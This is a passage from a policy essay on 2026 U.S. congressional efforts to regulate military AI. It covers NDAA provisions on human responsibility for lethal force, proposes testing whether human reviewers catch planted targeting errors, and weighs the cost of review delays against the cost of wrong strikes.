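Congress worked on rules for military AI for much of 2026 but did not settle them. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's annual defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with humans, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported the Senate committee's approval in July.

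The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the bill would create a programme to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. The programme could produce the record of near misses that outsiders now lack, if units report mistakes that people caught as well as those that caused harm. The Senate had by that date failed to open debate on its bill, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, was still tracking the legislation on 17 November. A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again.

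A commander could keep a human responsible for lethal force, which is a sound principle, and still never learn whether that human catches errors. A rule requiring testing would have to name the system and the conditions, set a minimum number of planted errors, and make units report both the errors they missed and the valid targets they refused. It would also have to cover decision-support software, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves out. Units could keep the results classified as long as an inspector general and the defence committees saw them.

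Congress has ways to enforce such a rule. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate's bill restricts officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. But units might then prepare for the test, making planted errors easier to spot every year, so outside testers would have to keep changing them.

### Does slower review cost lives?

The argument against adding checks is that they give an enemy time to attack. A launcher may fire again while a second reviewer looks for a map, and 37 sailors died on the Stark because its crew did not shoot. ARI accepts that too long a delay could give China or Russia an advantage if their systems attack at machine speed. The objection is right for urgent defence, and no general rule should require a crew under missile attack to check another file before firing.

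The argument from time pressure is much weaker for targets that planners chose days or weeks earlier. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision, but this assumes that one person makes every decision in turn on the day. Ten teams working in parallel would have more than 14 minutes for each, even if they did no work on the planned targets beforehand. The Minab school's walls had been standing for years, so there was time to notice them before the day of the strike.

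A rough calculation can separate the two situations. An extra check is worth its delay if

p × c × H > L × T,

where p is the chance that the target is wrong, c is the share of errors the check catches, H is the number of deaths from a wrong strike, L is the number of deaths per minute of delay, and T is the delay in minutes. Suppose that 2 per cent of targets are wrong, the check catches half of these, and a wrong strike kills ten people. The check saves 0.1 lives on average. If a hostile battery is killing one person an hour, a delay of up to 6 minutes is worthwhile. If the target is an empty depot that will still be there tomorrow, L is close to zero and the delay costs almost nothing. The law also requires feasible precautions, so the calculation can't justify skipping a check that the force has time to do.

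Wrong strikes also weaken a military campaign, because they use up missiles and leave the real targets standing. Central Command made this argument to Hegseth in 2025, when it wrote that the civilian-harm programme "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal". It predicted that cuts would increase the risk of misidentified targets. All 11 commands he polled opposed abolishing the programme, although nine accepted a 65 per cent cut in staff. The Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant. The commanders were defending their own staff and published no figures on accuracy, but they would also have suffered most if the reviews had slowed their operations.

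An exercise could test this disagreement by giving two teams the same simulated attack with the same planted errors, but allowing one team 2 minutes for review and the other 10. Umpires would count each team's wrong strikes and the friendly losses caused by its delays, then repeat the exercise separately for urgent and planned targets.
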